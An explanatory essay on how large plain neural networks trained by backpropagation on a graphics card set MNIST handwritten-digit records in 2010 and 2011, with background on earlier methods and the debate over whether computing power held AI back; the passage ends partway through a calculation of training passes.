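# Plain backpropagation networks on graphics cards and the MNIST records of 2010 and 2011

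## What was done in 2010, and what is it supposed to show?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another using adjustable settings called weights. Training sets the weights from examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Luca Maria Gambardella and Jürgen Schmidhuber, working in Lugano, took the simplest kind of multilayer network, made it very large and trained it on a consumer graphics card with a method from the 1980s. They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.35%. The best earlier published figures, cited in their paper *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), were 0.39% and 0.40%, and both came from more complicated methods. In 2011 the group reduced the error rate to 0.31% by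 averaging the outputs of seven networks.

The 2010 result beat the old record by only four fewer errors in ten thousand digits. How it did so is more interesting. If an old method beats everything newer once it runs on a fast enough machine, then perhaps the people who worked on it in the 1980s lacked little besides fast machines. Whether that follows depends on which parts of the 2010 work were old and which were new.

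### What a plain network computes

A plain network, or multilayer perceptron, consists of layers of artificial neurons, with each neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer. Its design does not take into account that the inputs are pixels or that some pixels are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from the examples. Other kinds of network have this knowledge built in.

Each neuron does two small calculations. It multiplies every number it receives by the weight on that connection and adds up the products, together with a constant called the bias:

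x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + b

It then passes the total through a squashing function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the output within fixed limits. A common choice is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which runs from 0 to 1. Cireşan and colleagues used a stretched hyperbolic tangent, which has the same shape but runs from about −1.7 to 1.7.

Without the curve, a stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing. The curve also has to be smooth so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, which lets a procedure improve the network little by little. The online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, contrasts this with older artificial neurons that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. With those, a tiny change to one weight can flip a neuron completely and upset the network's answers on many other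 images.

For MNIST, the first layer receives 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image. The last layer has ten neurons, one per digit, and the strongest output is the network's answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers. The network that made 35 errors had five of them and about 12 million weights.

### How backpropagation changes the weights

Training begins with small random weights and a measure of how wrong the output is. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, took half the squared difference between the actual output y and the desired output d, summed over the output neurons. Gradient descent then asks, for each weight, how the error E would respond to a slight change in that weight, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

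Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w

Here ε is the step size, usually called the learning rate. Backpropagation computes the derivative for every weight with one forward pass and one backward pass through the layers, applying the chain rule of calculus from the output towards the input. Finding the derivatives by changing 12 million weights one at a time, and running the network again after each change, would take far too long.

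A chain of two neurons without biases is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the input is 1, the weight into the hidden neuron is 0.5, the weight from there to the output neuron is 1.0, and the desired output is 1.

- **Forwards.** The hidden neuron receives 0.5 and puts out 0.622. The output neuron receives 0.622 and puts out 0.651. The error is ½ × (0.651 − 1)², or 0.061.
- **Backwards, later weight.** The output is 0.349 too low. The slope of the squashing curve at this point is 0.651 × 0.349, or 0.227, and multiplying the two gives −0.079. That is how the error responds to the output neuron's total input. Multiplied by the 0.622 that came along the connection, it gives a derivative of −0.049 for the later weight.
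- **Backwards, earlier weight.** The same −0.079 travels back across the weight of 1.0. Multiplied by the hidden neuron's slope of 0.235 and by the input of 1, it gives −0.019.

With a step size of 1, the weights become 1.049 and 0.519. The output rises to 0.659 and the error falls to 0.058. Training repeats this update a very large number of times with different examples.

The earlier weight received well under half the correction of the later one. This shrinkage compounds over many layers, which was a standard reason to doubt that backpropagation could train deep plain networks.

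A network's weights can be changed after each example, which is called online training, or after adding up the derivatives over all the examples. Rumelhart and colleagues mention the first method but used the second in their own experiments. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, report that online training usually reaches a good solution considerably faster when the training set is large and repetitive, as a set of handwritten digits is. Cireşan and colleagues also trained online. For a network of 12 million weights, one pass through 60,000 images therefore requires more than 700 billion individual weight updates.

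None of this was new in 2010, or entirely new in 1986. LeCun and colleagues trace the basic idea of backpropagation to control theory in the early 1960s, and credit Rumelhart and others with making it popular for neural networks.

### The digits

MNIST dates from 1994 and mixes digits from two older collections made by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST meant one collection, written by Census Bureau employees, for training and the other, written by high-school students, for testing. The employees wrote much more neatly, so a system could do badly in the test because the students' handwriting was unlike anything in its training data. A researcher comparing two methods would have trouble telling whether a poor result came from this difference or from a weakness in the method.

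According to LeCun and colleagues, the makers of MNIST fixed the problem by dividing the 500 students into two groups of 250. They put one group's digits into a new training set and the other's into a new test set, nearly 30,000 digits each, then brought both sets up to 60,000 with digits written by Census employees. No student contributed to both sets, so a good score requires coping with unfamiliar handwriting. They also shrank each black-and-white original to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which produced shades of grey along the edges, and placed it in a 28 by 28 image with its centre of mass in the middle.

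Only 10,000 of the 60,000 test images were ever released. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the whole set from the NIST originals in *Cold Case*, and they suspect the rest were left out because handling all 60,000 was annoyingly slow on the computers of the time. They also found small mistakes in the published description, which misnames the collections and lists 58,527 digits in the students' collection instead of 58,646.

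Who wrote the 10,000 test images matters more for interpreting an error rate. The first 5,001 come from 250 teenage students, and the other 4,999 from only 48 Census employees. Yadav and Bottou note that the employees' clean digits add little to the total error, so good systems differ mostly in their errors on the students' digits.

### The graphics card

An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few powerful cores, each of which can work quickly through a long and varied list of instructions. The CPU in the Lugano computer had four. A graphics card (GPU) has many simpler units that run the same short program on different pieces of data at the same time. Manufacturers designed it that way because drawing a picture requires much the same calculation for every pixel.

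A plain network needs many calculations that can run at the same time. In the first hidden layer of the 35-error network, each of the 2,500 neurons adds up 784 products, and no neuron's sum depends on another's in the same layer. Only the layers have to be computed in order. Rumelhart and colleagues noted in 1986 that their backpropagation procedure would be easy to implement in parallel hardware.

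Cireşan and colleagues considered two other ways to speed up training, but both looked poor in 2010. Communication delays between machines would hold back a cluster, and the CPU's own instructions for handling several numbers at once could give a factor of four at best. The graphics card, a GTX 280, ran the forward and backward calculations 40 times faster than the CPU. The best network took 114.5 hours to train. On the CPU it would have taken roughly half a year, and researchers usually need more than one attempt to get a network right.

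Graphics cards had become easier to program as well as faster. Until 2007, anyone who wanted to use one for something other than graphics had to write the problem as a series of drawing operations. Researchers ran small networks that way in 2005, with modest gains. Then the manufacturer NVIDIA released CUDA, a programming language much like C, which made the cards practical for general calculation.

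### The compute-bottleneck thesis

The idea that slow computers were the main thing holding AI back is much older than the 2010 record. Its best-known advocate is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was working on computer vision at Stanford in the 1970s. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), Moravec estimated how many simple image operations the human visual system performs each second and found that the laboratory's PDP-10 computer was too slow by a factor of about a million. Moravec called this gap "a reason for disappointing progress" and drew an analogy with early aircraft, writing that "with enough power anything will fly", whereas a weak engine demands a nearly perfect design.

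The later, historical version is in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Moravec says AI research "marked time" for those thirty years. According to Moravec (1998), *Power and Presence*, this happened because budgets per machine fell about as fast as computing got cheaper. AI researchers used ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s, million-dollar machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Moravec also blames "habit and a lingering opinion" that the early machines should have been good enough.

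After 1990 the machines could hardly get any cheaper, so they got faster instead, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec saw the results straight away, writing that "Seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting." Machines were reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. At around 10 MIPS, programs could read print with hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, some programs learned unusual typefaces from examples, and handwriting recognisers followed a similar path. Chess serves as a rough comparison group. Computer companies lent chess programmers their biggest machines throughout the freeze, and progress in chess never stalled.

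Most of the field did not believe this. In Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, represents the orthodoxy of the 1970s. He held that existing computers were sufficient and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In his notes on Moravec's 1976 essay, McCarthy (1976), *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power. But he saw no guarantee that current ideas would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power, and he flatly denied Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

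McCarthy also argued that if a brute-force method for vision existed, somebody should be able to show it working slowly, without waiting for the fast computer. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 could fully process one large picture in 160,000 seconds, about two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. It is a good challenge, but it suits a method that has to be trained less well than one that only has to be run, because a trained network needs many passes through thousands of images before there is anything to show.

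The thesis still has adherents. Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, calls it the "Compute Theory of Everything" and describes coming to accept it in 2021, when a simple system trained with far more computing power outperformed specialised computer vision designs that had taken months of careful work.

### Why 2010 looks like a test, and what the inference needs

Moravec's historical evidence is a correlation. Computers got faster after 1990 and AI got better, but ideas, data and commercial interest were changing in the same years. A proper test would keep the method fixed and change only the hardware.

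Cireşan and colleagues framed their work in much the same way. They asked whether deep plain networks trained by backpropagation did not work, or whether they "just need more training time". They used a graphics card to make the extra training practical, and a type of network that had long trailed more complex methods on MNIST set a new record. They concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but added that the future would belong to methods combining both.

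In Moravec's account, the freeze ended around 1990, twenty years before the 2010 record. The record therefore cannot show that AI stood still between 1960 and 1990 because its computers got no faster. At most, it supports the more general claim that a good method can seem mediocre until machines are fast enough for it. For that claim to explain the 1980s, three further things have to be true.

The argument first requires that everything in the recipe except the computing power was available earlier. Backpropagation clearly was. But in their abstract, Cireşan and colleagues list "numerous deformed training images" among the things they needed, along with graphics cards, many layers and many neurons. These images are copies of the MNIST digits that a program has slightly rotated, stretched or bent. The bending technique dates from 2003, and the 60,000 labelled digits from 1994. A researcher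 in 1986 with a fast enough computer would have had neither, so it matters a good deal whether that researcher could easily have come up with substitutes.

The argument also requires that the low error be due to the computing power. This is hard to establish because speed, network size and training data depend on one another. Distorted images are of little use without the time to train on them, and Cireşan and colleagues credit the constant supply of fresh distortions for the ability of so large a network to handle digits it had not seen before. Comparing 0.35% with the error rates of the 1990s does not separate the effects of the three factors. That would require a set of runs in which one factor varies and the others are held fixed.

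Finally, handwritten digits have to be a fair sample of the problems on which AI was stuck. The economist Robin Hanson made almost the same point to Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). He objected that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting precisely because they thought processor speed limited those fields, and had instead worked on problems they thought were limited by how much a program had to know. Finding that speed matters in the fields where everyone expected it to matter tells us little about the rest. Moravec replied that the researchers had misjudged their own problems, because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs vast amounts of both computation and knowledge. He maintained that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would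 also make it faster to acquire all that knowledge, and did not get a direct answer.

Two years later, Moravec made a similar distinction in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000). The view that existing hardware is sufficient and only concepts are missing, he wrote, "can seem plausible for reasoning, but it is preposterous for sensing". Digit recognition is an easy case of sensing because the images are small and grey, there are only ten possible answers, and a program can produce extra examples by bending the ones it has. Even if the first two conditions hold, someone like McCarthy could accept a success in digit recognition and still believe that progress in reasoning depended on new ideas.

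## How well had plain networks done on these digits before 2010?

In 1998 the best plain network on the ordinary MNIST digits made 245 errors on the 10,000 test images. By 2003 the best one made 70. *The MNIST Database*, where LeCun, Cortes and Burges kept a list of results, includes no better plain network from before 2010. Convolutional networks made fewer errors than plain ones throughout this period.

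Convolutional networks also learn by backpropagation, but they have some knowledge of images built in. Each neuron in the first layer receives only a small patch of the image, typically 5 by 5 pixels, and a grid of these neurons shares one set of weights. The same weights can therefore detect the end of a stroke anywhere in the image, and the network has far fewer weights to learn.

The table below shows how both kinds of network did with and without distorted copies of the training images. Affine distortions shift, scale, rotate or slant the whole digit, so straight strokes stay straight, while elastic distortions bend it. The 1998 figures come from LeCun and colleagues, the 2003 figures from *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, and the 2006 figures from *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an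 Energy-Based Model* by Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues.

| Year | Network (hidden neurons) | No distortions | Affine | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Plain (300) | 4.7% | 3.6% | – |
| 1998 | Plain (1,000) | 4.5% | 3.8% | – |
| 1998 | Plain, two hidden layers (300, 100) | 3.05% | 2.50% | – |
| 1998 | Plain, two hidden layers (1,000, 150) | 2.95% | 2.45% | – |
| 1998 | Convolutional, LeNet-5 | 0.95% | 0.8% | – |
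| 1998 | Three convolutional networks, boosted LeNet-4 | – | 0.7% | – |
| 2003 | Plain (800) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 2003 | Convolutional | – | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 2006 | Convolutional, random starting weights | 0.70% | – | 0.49% |
| 2006 | Convolutional, pre-trained first layer | 0.60% | – | 0.39% |

### The 1998 comparison

Making the plain networks wider hardly helped. The network with 1,000 hidden neurons has more than three times as many weights as the one with 300, but it made only 20 fewer errors. When both were trained on distorted images, it made 20 more. These differences are small, since LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty in each figure at about 0.1 percentage points. Adding a second hidden layer helped much more. Placing 100 neurons behind the original 300 added about 28,000 weights and cut the errors from 470 to 305. Widening this two-layer network again helped very little.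 In 1998, these results gave little reason to expect that a plain network with 12 million weights would be worth building.

The convolutional networks looked far more promising. LeNet-1, an early and very small one, had about 2,600 adjustable weights, roughly 1% as many as the smallest plain network in the table. Its error rate was 1.7%, not much more than a third of that network's. LeNet-5 had 60,000 weights and an error rate below 1%. The best score, 0.7%, came from using a technique called boosting to combine three copies of a network called LeNet-4. The first copy trained in the usual way, the second on a mixture in which half the images were ones the first had got wrong, and the third on images where the first two disagreed. At test time, the combined system added the three outputs together.

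To explain the gap, LeCun and colleagues wrote that a large enough plain network could in principle learn to recognise digits in slightly different positions and shapes. But it would probably have to learn similar detectors separately for many places in the image, which would take a very large number of training examples. Cireşan and colleagues later built a network that largely fits this description and trained it on a very large number of examples.

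None of these networks trained for long by later standards. The multilayer networks got 10 to 20 passes through the training set, which for LeNet-5 meant two to three days on one 200 MHz processor. LeNet-5's test error levelled off after about ten passes, so its makers had no obvious reason to continue. They also kept the training time fixed when they added 540,000 distorted images to the 60,000 originals. Training still equalled 20 passes through the original set, so LeNet-5 processed each image only twice. If the plain networks trained under the same limit, it is less surprising that distortions brought them "only marginal improvement".

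Plain networks could already do fairly well in the mid-1990s if a program first removed part of the variation in handwriting. A short program can straighten a slanted digit by shifting its rows sideways until the main axis is vertical. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995), LeCun, Jackel and colleagues reported that a plain network with 300 hidden neurons had an error rate of 1.6% instead of 4.7% on these deslanted images, cropped to 20 by 20 pixels. They trained the network on a parallel supercomputer called MUSIC and gave the equivalent time on a Sparc 10 workstation as seven days, compared with 20 for LeNet-5 and 35 for the boosted LeNet-4.

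### Support vector machines take over

Neural networks then went out of fashion. Simard and colleagues recall that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading conference in the field, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" did better.

A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. For digits, the usual approach is to train ten machines, each separating one digit from the other nine. The boundary is flat in a space whose coordinates include products of several pixel values, so it can curve in the space of the pixels themselves. Only the examples closest to the boundary, called the support vectors, determine its position, so retraining without the others would not move it.

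Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, reported a 1.4% error rate on MNIST with no distortions. Like a plain network, their method had no built-in knowledge of images, and it would score the same if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. The plain networks of the time, with error rates of 2.95% or worse on these digits, were therefore less accurate than a method that had no more information about images than they did.

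Burges and Schölkopf then added some knowledge of images without much extra computation. Since only the support vectors matter, they shifted those by one pixel in each of four directions and trained a second machine on the result. This "virtual" support vector machine roughly doubled the training time and lowered the error rate to 1.0%, and a different choice of curve later lowered it to 0.8%. They conceded that their machines did not yet match the boosted LeNet-4. By 2002 support vector machines had caught up. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, describes a version with 13 shifted copies of each support vector and deslanted images, which had an error rate of 0.56%. Simard and colleagues round this to 0.6%.

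Other groups got good results by comparing shapes directly. One method marks points along the outline of a digit, describes each by the positions of the other points around it, and then looks for the training digit whose outline needs the least bending to match. It made 63 errors. Keysers's own method, which shifts each pixel of the test image slightly to match it with its best counterpart in a training image, made 54. A Hitachi system that combined careful preprocessing with a support vector machine made 42. All of these methods are much more elaborate than a plain network, and they made fewer errors than any plain network on record.

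### Bending the digits

In 2003, Simard and colleagues at Microsoft used neural networks to get the best results on MNIST again. They thought the most important thing was to have as large a training set as possible, and they found a better way to enlarge it. They argued that it is easy to produce plausible variations of a handwritten digit but hard to write a program that ignores them. A learning algorithm can learn to ignore these variations by itself if it gets enough examples of them.

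Affine distortions miss much of the variation in real handwriting, because a shaky hand does not slant a whole digit evenly. Simard and colleagues used a four-step procedure to imitate "uncontrolled oscillations of the hand muscles, dampened by inertia".

1. For every pixel, draw two random numbers between −1 and 1. One is a horizontal displacement, Δx, and the other a vertical displacement, Δy.
2. Smooth both sets of numbers with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped weighting that replaces each displacement by an average of those around it. Its width in pixels is σ. Neighbouring pixels now move in similar directions. Averaging random numbers also shrinks them, so rescale the whole field to a standard size.
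3. Multiply every displacement by a number α, which sets how strong the distortion is.
4. Compute each pixel of the new image by looking up the original image at the displaced position.

The smoothing width σ determines the kind of distortion. If σ is very small, every pixel moves independently and the digit turns into noise, and if it is very large, all pixels move the same way and the digit only shifts. At values in between, the digit bends as if drawn on rubber. The best values for MNIST were σ = 4 and α = 34, on images enlarged slightly to 29 by 29 pixels. However, a caption in the same paper gives σ = 8 as the value that corresponds to a human hand and σ = 4 as producing too much variability, so it apparently helps to train on digits somewhat more distorted than real ones.

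The last step needs interpolation, because a displaced position usually falls between pixels. In the example that Simard and colleagues work through, the pixel at (0, 0) has a displacement of Δx = 1.75 and Δy = −0.5, so its new grey value is whatever the original image has at (1.75, −0.5). Four pixels surround that point. The upper two, at (1, 0) and (2, 0), have the values 3 and 7, and the lower two, at (1, −1) and (2, −1), have the values 5 and 9. The point lies three quarters of the way from left to right, which gives

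3 + 0.75 × (7 − 3) = 6 along the top, and
5 + 0.75 × (9 − 5) = 8 along the bottom.

It lies halfway between top and bottom, so the new value is 7. Positions outside the image count as background.

Keysers reported that Simard and colleagues made new distorted images for each training pass and discarded them afterwards, producing about 1,000 variants of each original digit. Keysers saw this as the one slight advantage of neural networks over their rivals, since networks train in many passes and can use different images each time.

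Simard and colleagues used the first 50,000 training images for training and the other 10,000 to choose settings. They dropped several refinements customary at the time after finding that these did not help. Their plain network had a single hidden layer of 800 neurons. It made about 160 errors without distortions, 110 with affine distortions and 70 with elastic ones. The convolutional network, with 5 filters in its first layer and 50 in its second, made 60 errors with affine distortions and 42 with elastic ones, a new record that the paper rounds to 0.4%.

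A plain network trained on bent digits had come close to a convolutional network trained on slanted ones, and had matched the boosted LeNet-4 that held the record in the 1990s. Training on distorted digits cut the plain network's errors by more than half. Simard and colleagues still concluded that the advantage of convolutional networks would last. They wrote that a plain network could not easily infer the layout of an image, even from a training set as large as theirs. Their plain network had one hidden layer and well under a million weights.

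### From 4.5% to 1.6% with nearly the same network

Without distortions, the 2003 network had an error rate of 1.6%. Five years earlier, a plain network with 1,000 hidden neurons had an error rate of 4.5% on the same digits. The 2003 network made about a third as many errors, even though it was slightly smaller and trained on 10,000 fewer images.

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) list similar error rates in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, with 1.53% for a plain network with the same 800 hidden neurons and 1.51% for one with two hidden layers.

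Simard and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that computers had become about 30 times faster, so they could run hundreds of passes where LeCun and colleagues had run 10 to 20. The second is that they measured error with cross-entropy instead of squared error. With squared error, backpropagation multiplies the output's error by the slope of the squashing curve, as in the two-neuron example earlier. That slope is close to zero when a neuron's output is near the wrong extreme, so some of the worst mistakes lead to the smallest corrections. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct digit. The slope cancels out of its derivative, so these mistakes lead to large corrections. Simard and colleagues found that networks trained faster with cross-entropy.

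The change of error measure cannot be the main reason. Simard and colleagues' plain network, trained with elastic distortions, reached 0.9% error with the old squared-error measure and 0.7% with cross-entropy, so a network using the old measure could evidently do very well given good data and enough passes. The most likely cause is therefore the number of passes, which depended on the hardware. Simard and colleagues similarly suggested that some of the field's tricks of the trade "may have arisen from computational speed limitations" that no longer applied.

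The 2003 paper understates how much plain networks had improved since 1998. Its table of results compares its own plain networks with a 1998 network that had an error rate of 1.6%, which is labelled "affine" in the table and given 1,000 hidden neurons in the text. But in the 1998 paper, 1.6% belongs to the network with 300 hidden neurons on deslanted images, without any distortions. The 1,000-neuron network with affine distortions had an error rate of 3.8%. Plain networks with affine distortions had therefore improved from 3.8% to 1.1% in five years, not from 1.6% to 1.1% as the table makes it appear.

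The 1998 figures also call for some caution. As a baseline, LeCun and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a test image with every training image pixel by pixel and copies the label of the closest few. Its error rate on the ordinary digits was 5.0%. Their results list also has a later entry by Kenneth Wilder of the University of Chicago, who used the same method and measure of distance, with no preprocessing, and got 3.09%. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training, so faster computers and extra passes cannot explain the difference. The number of neighbours may have differed, or the way the digits were centred, which affects this method according to the list. If a problem of this kind raised the error rates in the 1998 experiments on ordinary digits, it may have hurt the plain networks too, and longer training would then account for less of the improvement.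 Running the 1998 network for several hundred passes, with its original images and squared error, would test this.

Even so, the 2003 result is early evidence for a modest version of the thesis that limited computing power held plain networks back. The plain networks of the 1990s were probably undertrained, so their poor scores made the method look worse than it was.

### From 0.40% to 0.39%

By the mid-2000s, very different methods had reached similar error rates. Keysers compared the error lists of four of them: Simard's convolutional network, the virtual support vector machine and the two shape-matching methods. All four had some way to handle distorted digits, and this seemed to matter more than the choice of learning algorithm. But their mistakes differed, and only eight digits appeared on all four lists. Keysers calculated that a majority vote among the four, with the convolutional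 network breaking ties, would make at most 35 errors.

Keysers's combined system had already reached an error rate of 0.35%, the figure that made the plain network famous in 2010. Keysers called the system hypothetical because, for two of the methods, the published lists showed only which digits were wrong and not what the method had classified them as. It is fair to rank an actual single network above a calculation from four sets of results, but Cireşan and colleagues do not mention Keysers's figure when they give the earlier records.

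Keysers also doubted that much further progress on MNIST would be meaningful. Researchers had been testing on the same 10,000 images for years, often several times with different settings, and some of the remaining digits were ambiguous even to people. The worry was only partly justified. On the 50,000 test digits that Yadav and Bottou later recovered, error rates changed slightly, but the ranking of methods stayed largely the same.

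The last improvement before 2010 came from unsupervised pre-training, in which a network first learns from unlabeled images and then is trained in the ordinary way. It appealed to researchers partly because they believed backpropagation alone could not train deep plain networks. Hinton and colleagues trained a deep network one layer at a time and reached an error rate of 1.25% without using distortions or information about how the pixels were arranged. The support vector machine had reached 1.4% and ordinary plain networks 1.5%. The largest plain network before 2010, according to Cireşan and colleagues, also used pre-training. It passed its output to a second classifier and had an error rate of 1%.

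Ranzato and colleagues applied the idea to a convolutional network. They cut 5-by-5-pixel patches from the MNIST digits and trained one program to describe each patch with 50 numbers, most of them close to zero, and another to rebuild the patch from that description. This training produced 50 filters, which they used as the starting weights of the network's first layer. They kept that layer fixed for the first ten passes and then let backpropagation adjust all the weights.

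With elastic distortions, the pre-trained network made 39 errors (0.39%). Ranzato and colleagues called this the best result ever reported on MNIST but added that it was not statistically different from Simard's 0.40%. The same network with random starting weights made 70 errors without the distorted images and 49 with them, so the distortions removed about twice as many errors as pre-training did.

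## How was the record-setting network built and trained?

Cireşan and colleagues went back to plain networks, without convolution or pre-training, and made them much larger and deeper than the 800-neuron network of 2003. They still trained on distorted images.

They trained five networks with the same method. Each has ten output neurons behind the hidden layers listed here.

| Network | Neurons in the hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Error rate | Lowest error rate at any point |
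|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% | 0.44% |
| 2 | 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| 4 | 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% | 0.32% |
| 5 | nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% | 0.43% |

A network changes throughout training, so Cireşan and colleagues had to choose which version to evaluate. They took the one with the fewest errors on a validation set, a group of images reserved for such choices, and ran it on the 10,000 test images. The fifth column gives the resulting error rates. The last column gives the lowest test error each network reached at any point in training. Identifying that version requires the test answers, so the proper result for network 4 is 0.35%, and 0.32% is only an indication of what it could achieve.

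Even the smallest network made 49 errors, compared with 70 for the plain network of 2003. Network 3 made 41, about as many as the convolutional network of 2003. Networks 2 to 4 each have the same layers as the network before plus a wider one at the front, so depth and width increase together. Network 5 is the deepest, but its layers are narrower. It has fewer weights than network 4 and made nine more errors.

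### Where the 12.11 million weights come from

The program treats each neuron's bias as the weight on a connection from an extra neuron that always puts out 1. A layer of n neurons that receives m numbers therefore has (m + 1) × n weights. For network 4 this gives:

| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | (841 + 1) × 2,500 | 2,105,000 |
| Second | (2,500 + 1) × 2,000 | 5,002,000 |
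| Third | (2,000 + 1) × 1,500 | 3,001,500 |
| Fourth | (1,500 + 1) × 1,000 | 1,501,000 |
| Fifth | (1,000 + 1) × 500 | 500,500 |
| Output | (500 + 1) × 10 | 5,010 |
| Total | | 12,115,010 |

The 841 inputs are the pixels of a 29 by 29 image, although MNIST digits are 28 by 28. Cireşan and colleagues (2010) write that they feed 784 pixel values into the network, but network 4 would then have only 11.97 million weights, fewer than the published count. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), which describes the later committee of seven networks, gives the figure of 841. Calculating with 841 inputs also reproduces the published weight counts of the other four networks, if the totals in millions are truncated to two decimal places instead of rounded.

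The extra row and column give each image a middle pixel, which simplifies the smoothing step of the elastic distortion procedure. The centre of an image 28 pixels wide falls between the 14th and 15th pixels, so the program enlarges each digit slightly, to 29 pixels, which makes the 15th pixel the middle one.

### New images for every pass

At the start of every pass, the program makes a new distorted copy of each of the 60,000 training images by combining three random changes.

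- **Scaling.** The width and the height each change by their own random percentage. The limit is somewhere between 15% and 20% in either direction.
- **Rotation or slant.** The program draws an angle of up to 15 degrees either way and uses it to rotate the digit or to slant it sideways. A slant of 15 degrees moves the top of the image by about 8 pixels relative to the bottom. For the digits 1 and 7 the limit is 7.5 degrees, because they look alike to begin with.
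- **Elastic distortion.** This is the 2003 procedure with a smoothing width σ of 5 to 6 pixels and a strength α of 36 to 38, both slightly higher than the values Simard and colleagues preferred.

These numbers came from early experiments with small networks. Cireşan and colleagues give ranges for most of them but do not say which values they used for which network, so anyone rebuilding network 4 has to choose. They would also need to copy the size of the square over which the program smooths the random displacements. It is 21 by 21 pixels, so it reaches only 10 pixels from the centre. With σ at 5 or 6, this cuts off the bell curve at two standard deviations or less, where it is still well above zero.

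The special limit for 1 and 7 reflects a little human knowledge about digits. The program needs the label of a training image to apply it. None of this happens at test time, when the network receives each digit unaltered.

The fresh images also meant that no training images had to be set aside for validation. Simard and colleagues had to give up 10,000. Cireşan and colleagues trained on distorted copies of all 60,000 and validated on the undistorted originals. This is a weaker check than using digits from unfamiliar writers, because the network has trained on thousands of variations of each original, so the validation error is probably too low. But they needed it only to choose which version of the network to keep from training, and it may be good enough for that.

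A network with 12 million weights trained on 60,000 examples could easily overfit, fitting its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones. The abstract of the journal version, *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), gives this risk as the reason for using distorted images.

### The training procedure

The procedure itself is short:

1. Set every weight to a random number between −0.05 and 0.05, with all values equally likely.
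2. Distort all 60,000 training images and convert the grey values, which run from 0 to 255, to numbers between −1 and 1.
3. Go through the images one by one, using backpropagation to change all the weights after each.
4. Count the errors on the undistorted training images, and keep a copy of the weights if there are fewer than ever before.
5. Reduce the learning rate slightly and go back to step 2.

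The learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.000001 during training. Online training updates the weights after each image, in the direction that reduces the error on that image. Large steps quickly bring the weights near good values but then keep them fluctuating. Smaller steps later in training let the updates from many images average out more. Training does not use momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that carries part of each weight change over into the next.

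For a total input a, the exact form of the stretched hyperbolic tangent is

y = 1.7159 × tanh(0.6666 × a)

LeCun and colleagues had used the same curve in 1998. With these two constants, inputs of 1 and −1 give outputs of almost exactly 1 and −1, so the signals stay on about the same scale as the pixel values.

The output layer is less certain. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues describe the stretched tanh as the curve for every neuron. Two years later, in a book chapter that combines their papers on the subject, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2012), *Deep Big Multilayer Perceptrons for Digit Recognition*, they add that the output layer is a softmax. A softmax turns the ten totals a₀ to a₉ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

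pₖ = e^(aₖ) / (e^(a₀) + e^(a₁) + … + e^(a₉))

One can read each softmax output as the probability of a digit. Neither text specifies the error measure. Softmax usually goes with cross-entropy, which Simard and colleagues had already found faster than squared error, so cross-entropy would be the obvious choice to try. According to the 2012 chapter, the starting weights and the rate at which the learning rate shrinks matter little as long as both are sensible.

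### How many passes, and how much arithmetic?

The 2010 paper does not give the number of passes. It can be worked out from the chapter, where the group explain that they multiplied the learning rate by 0.997 after every pass. At that pace the rate halves about every 231 passes. To get from 0.001 to 0.000001 it has to shrink by a factor of a thousand:

0.997ⁿ = 0.001, so n = ln(0.001) / ln(0.997) ≈ 2,300

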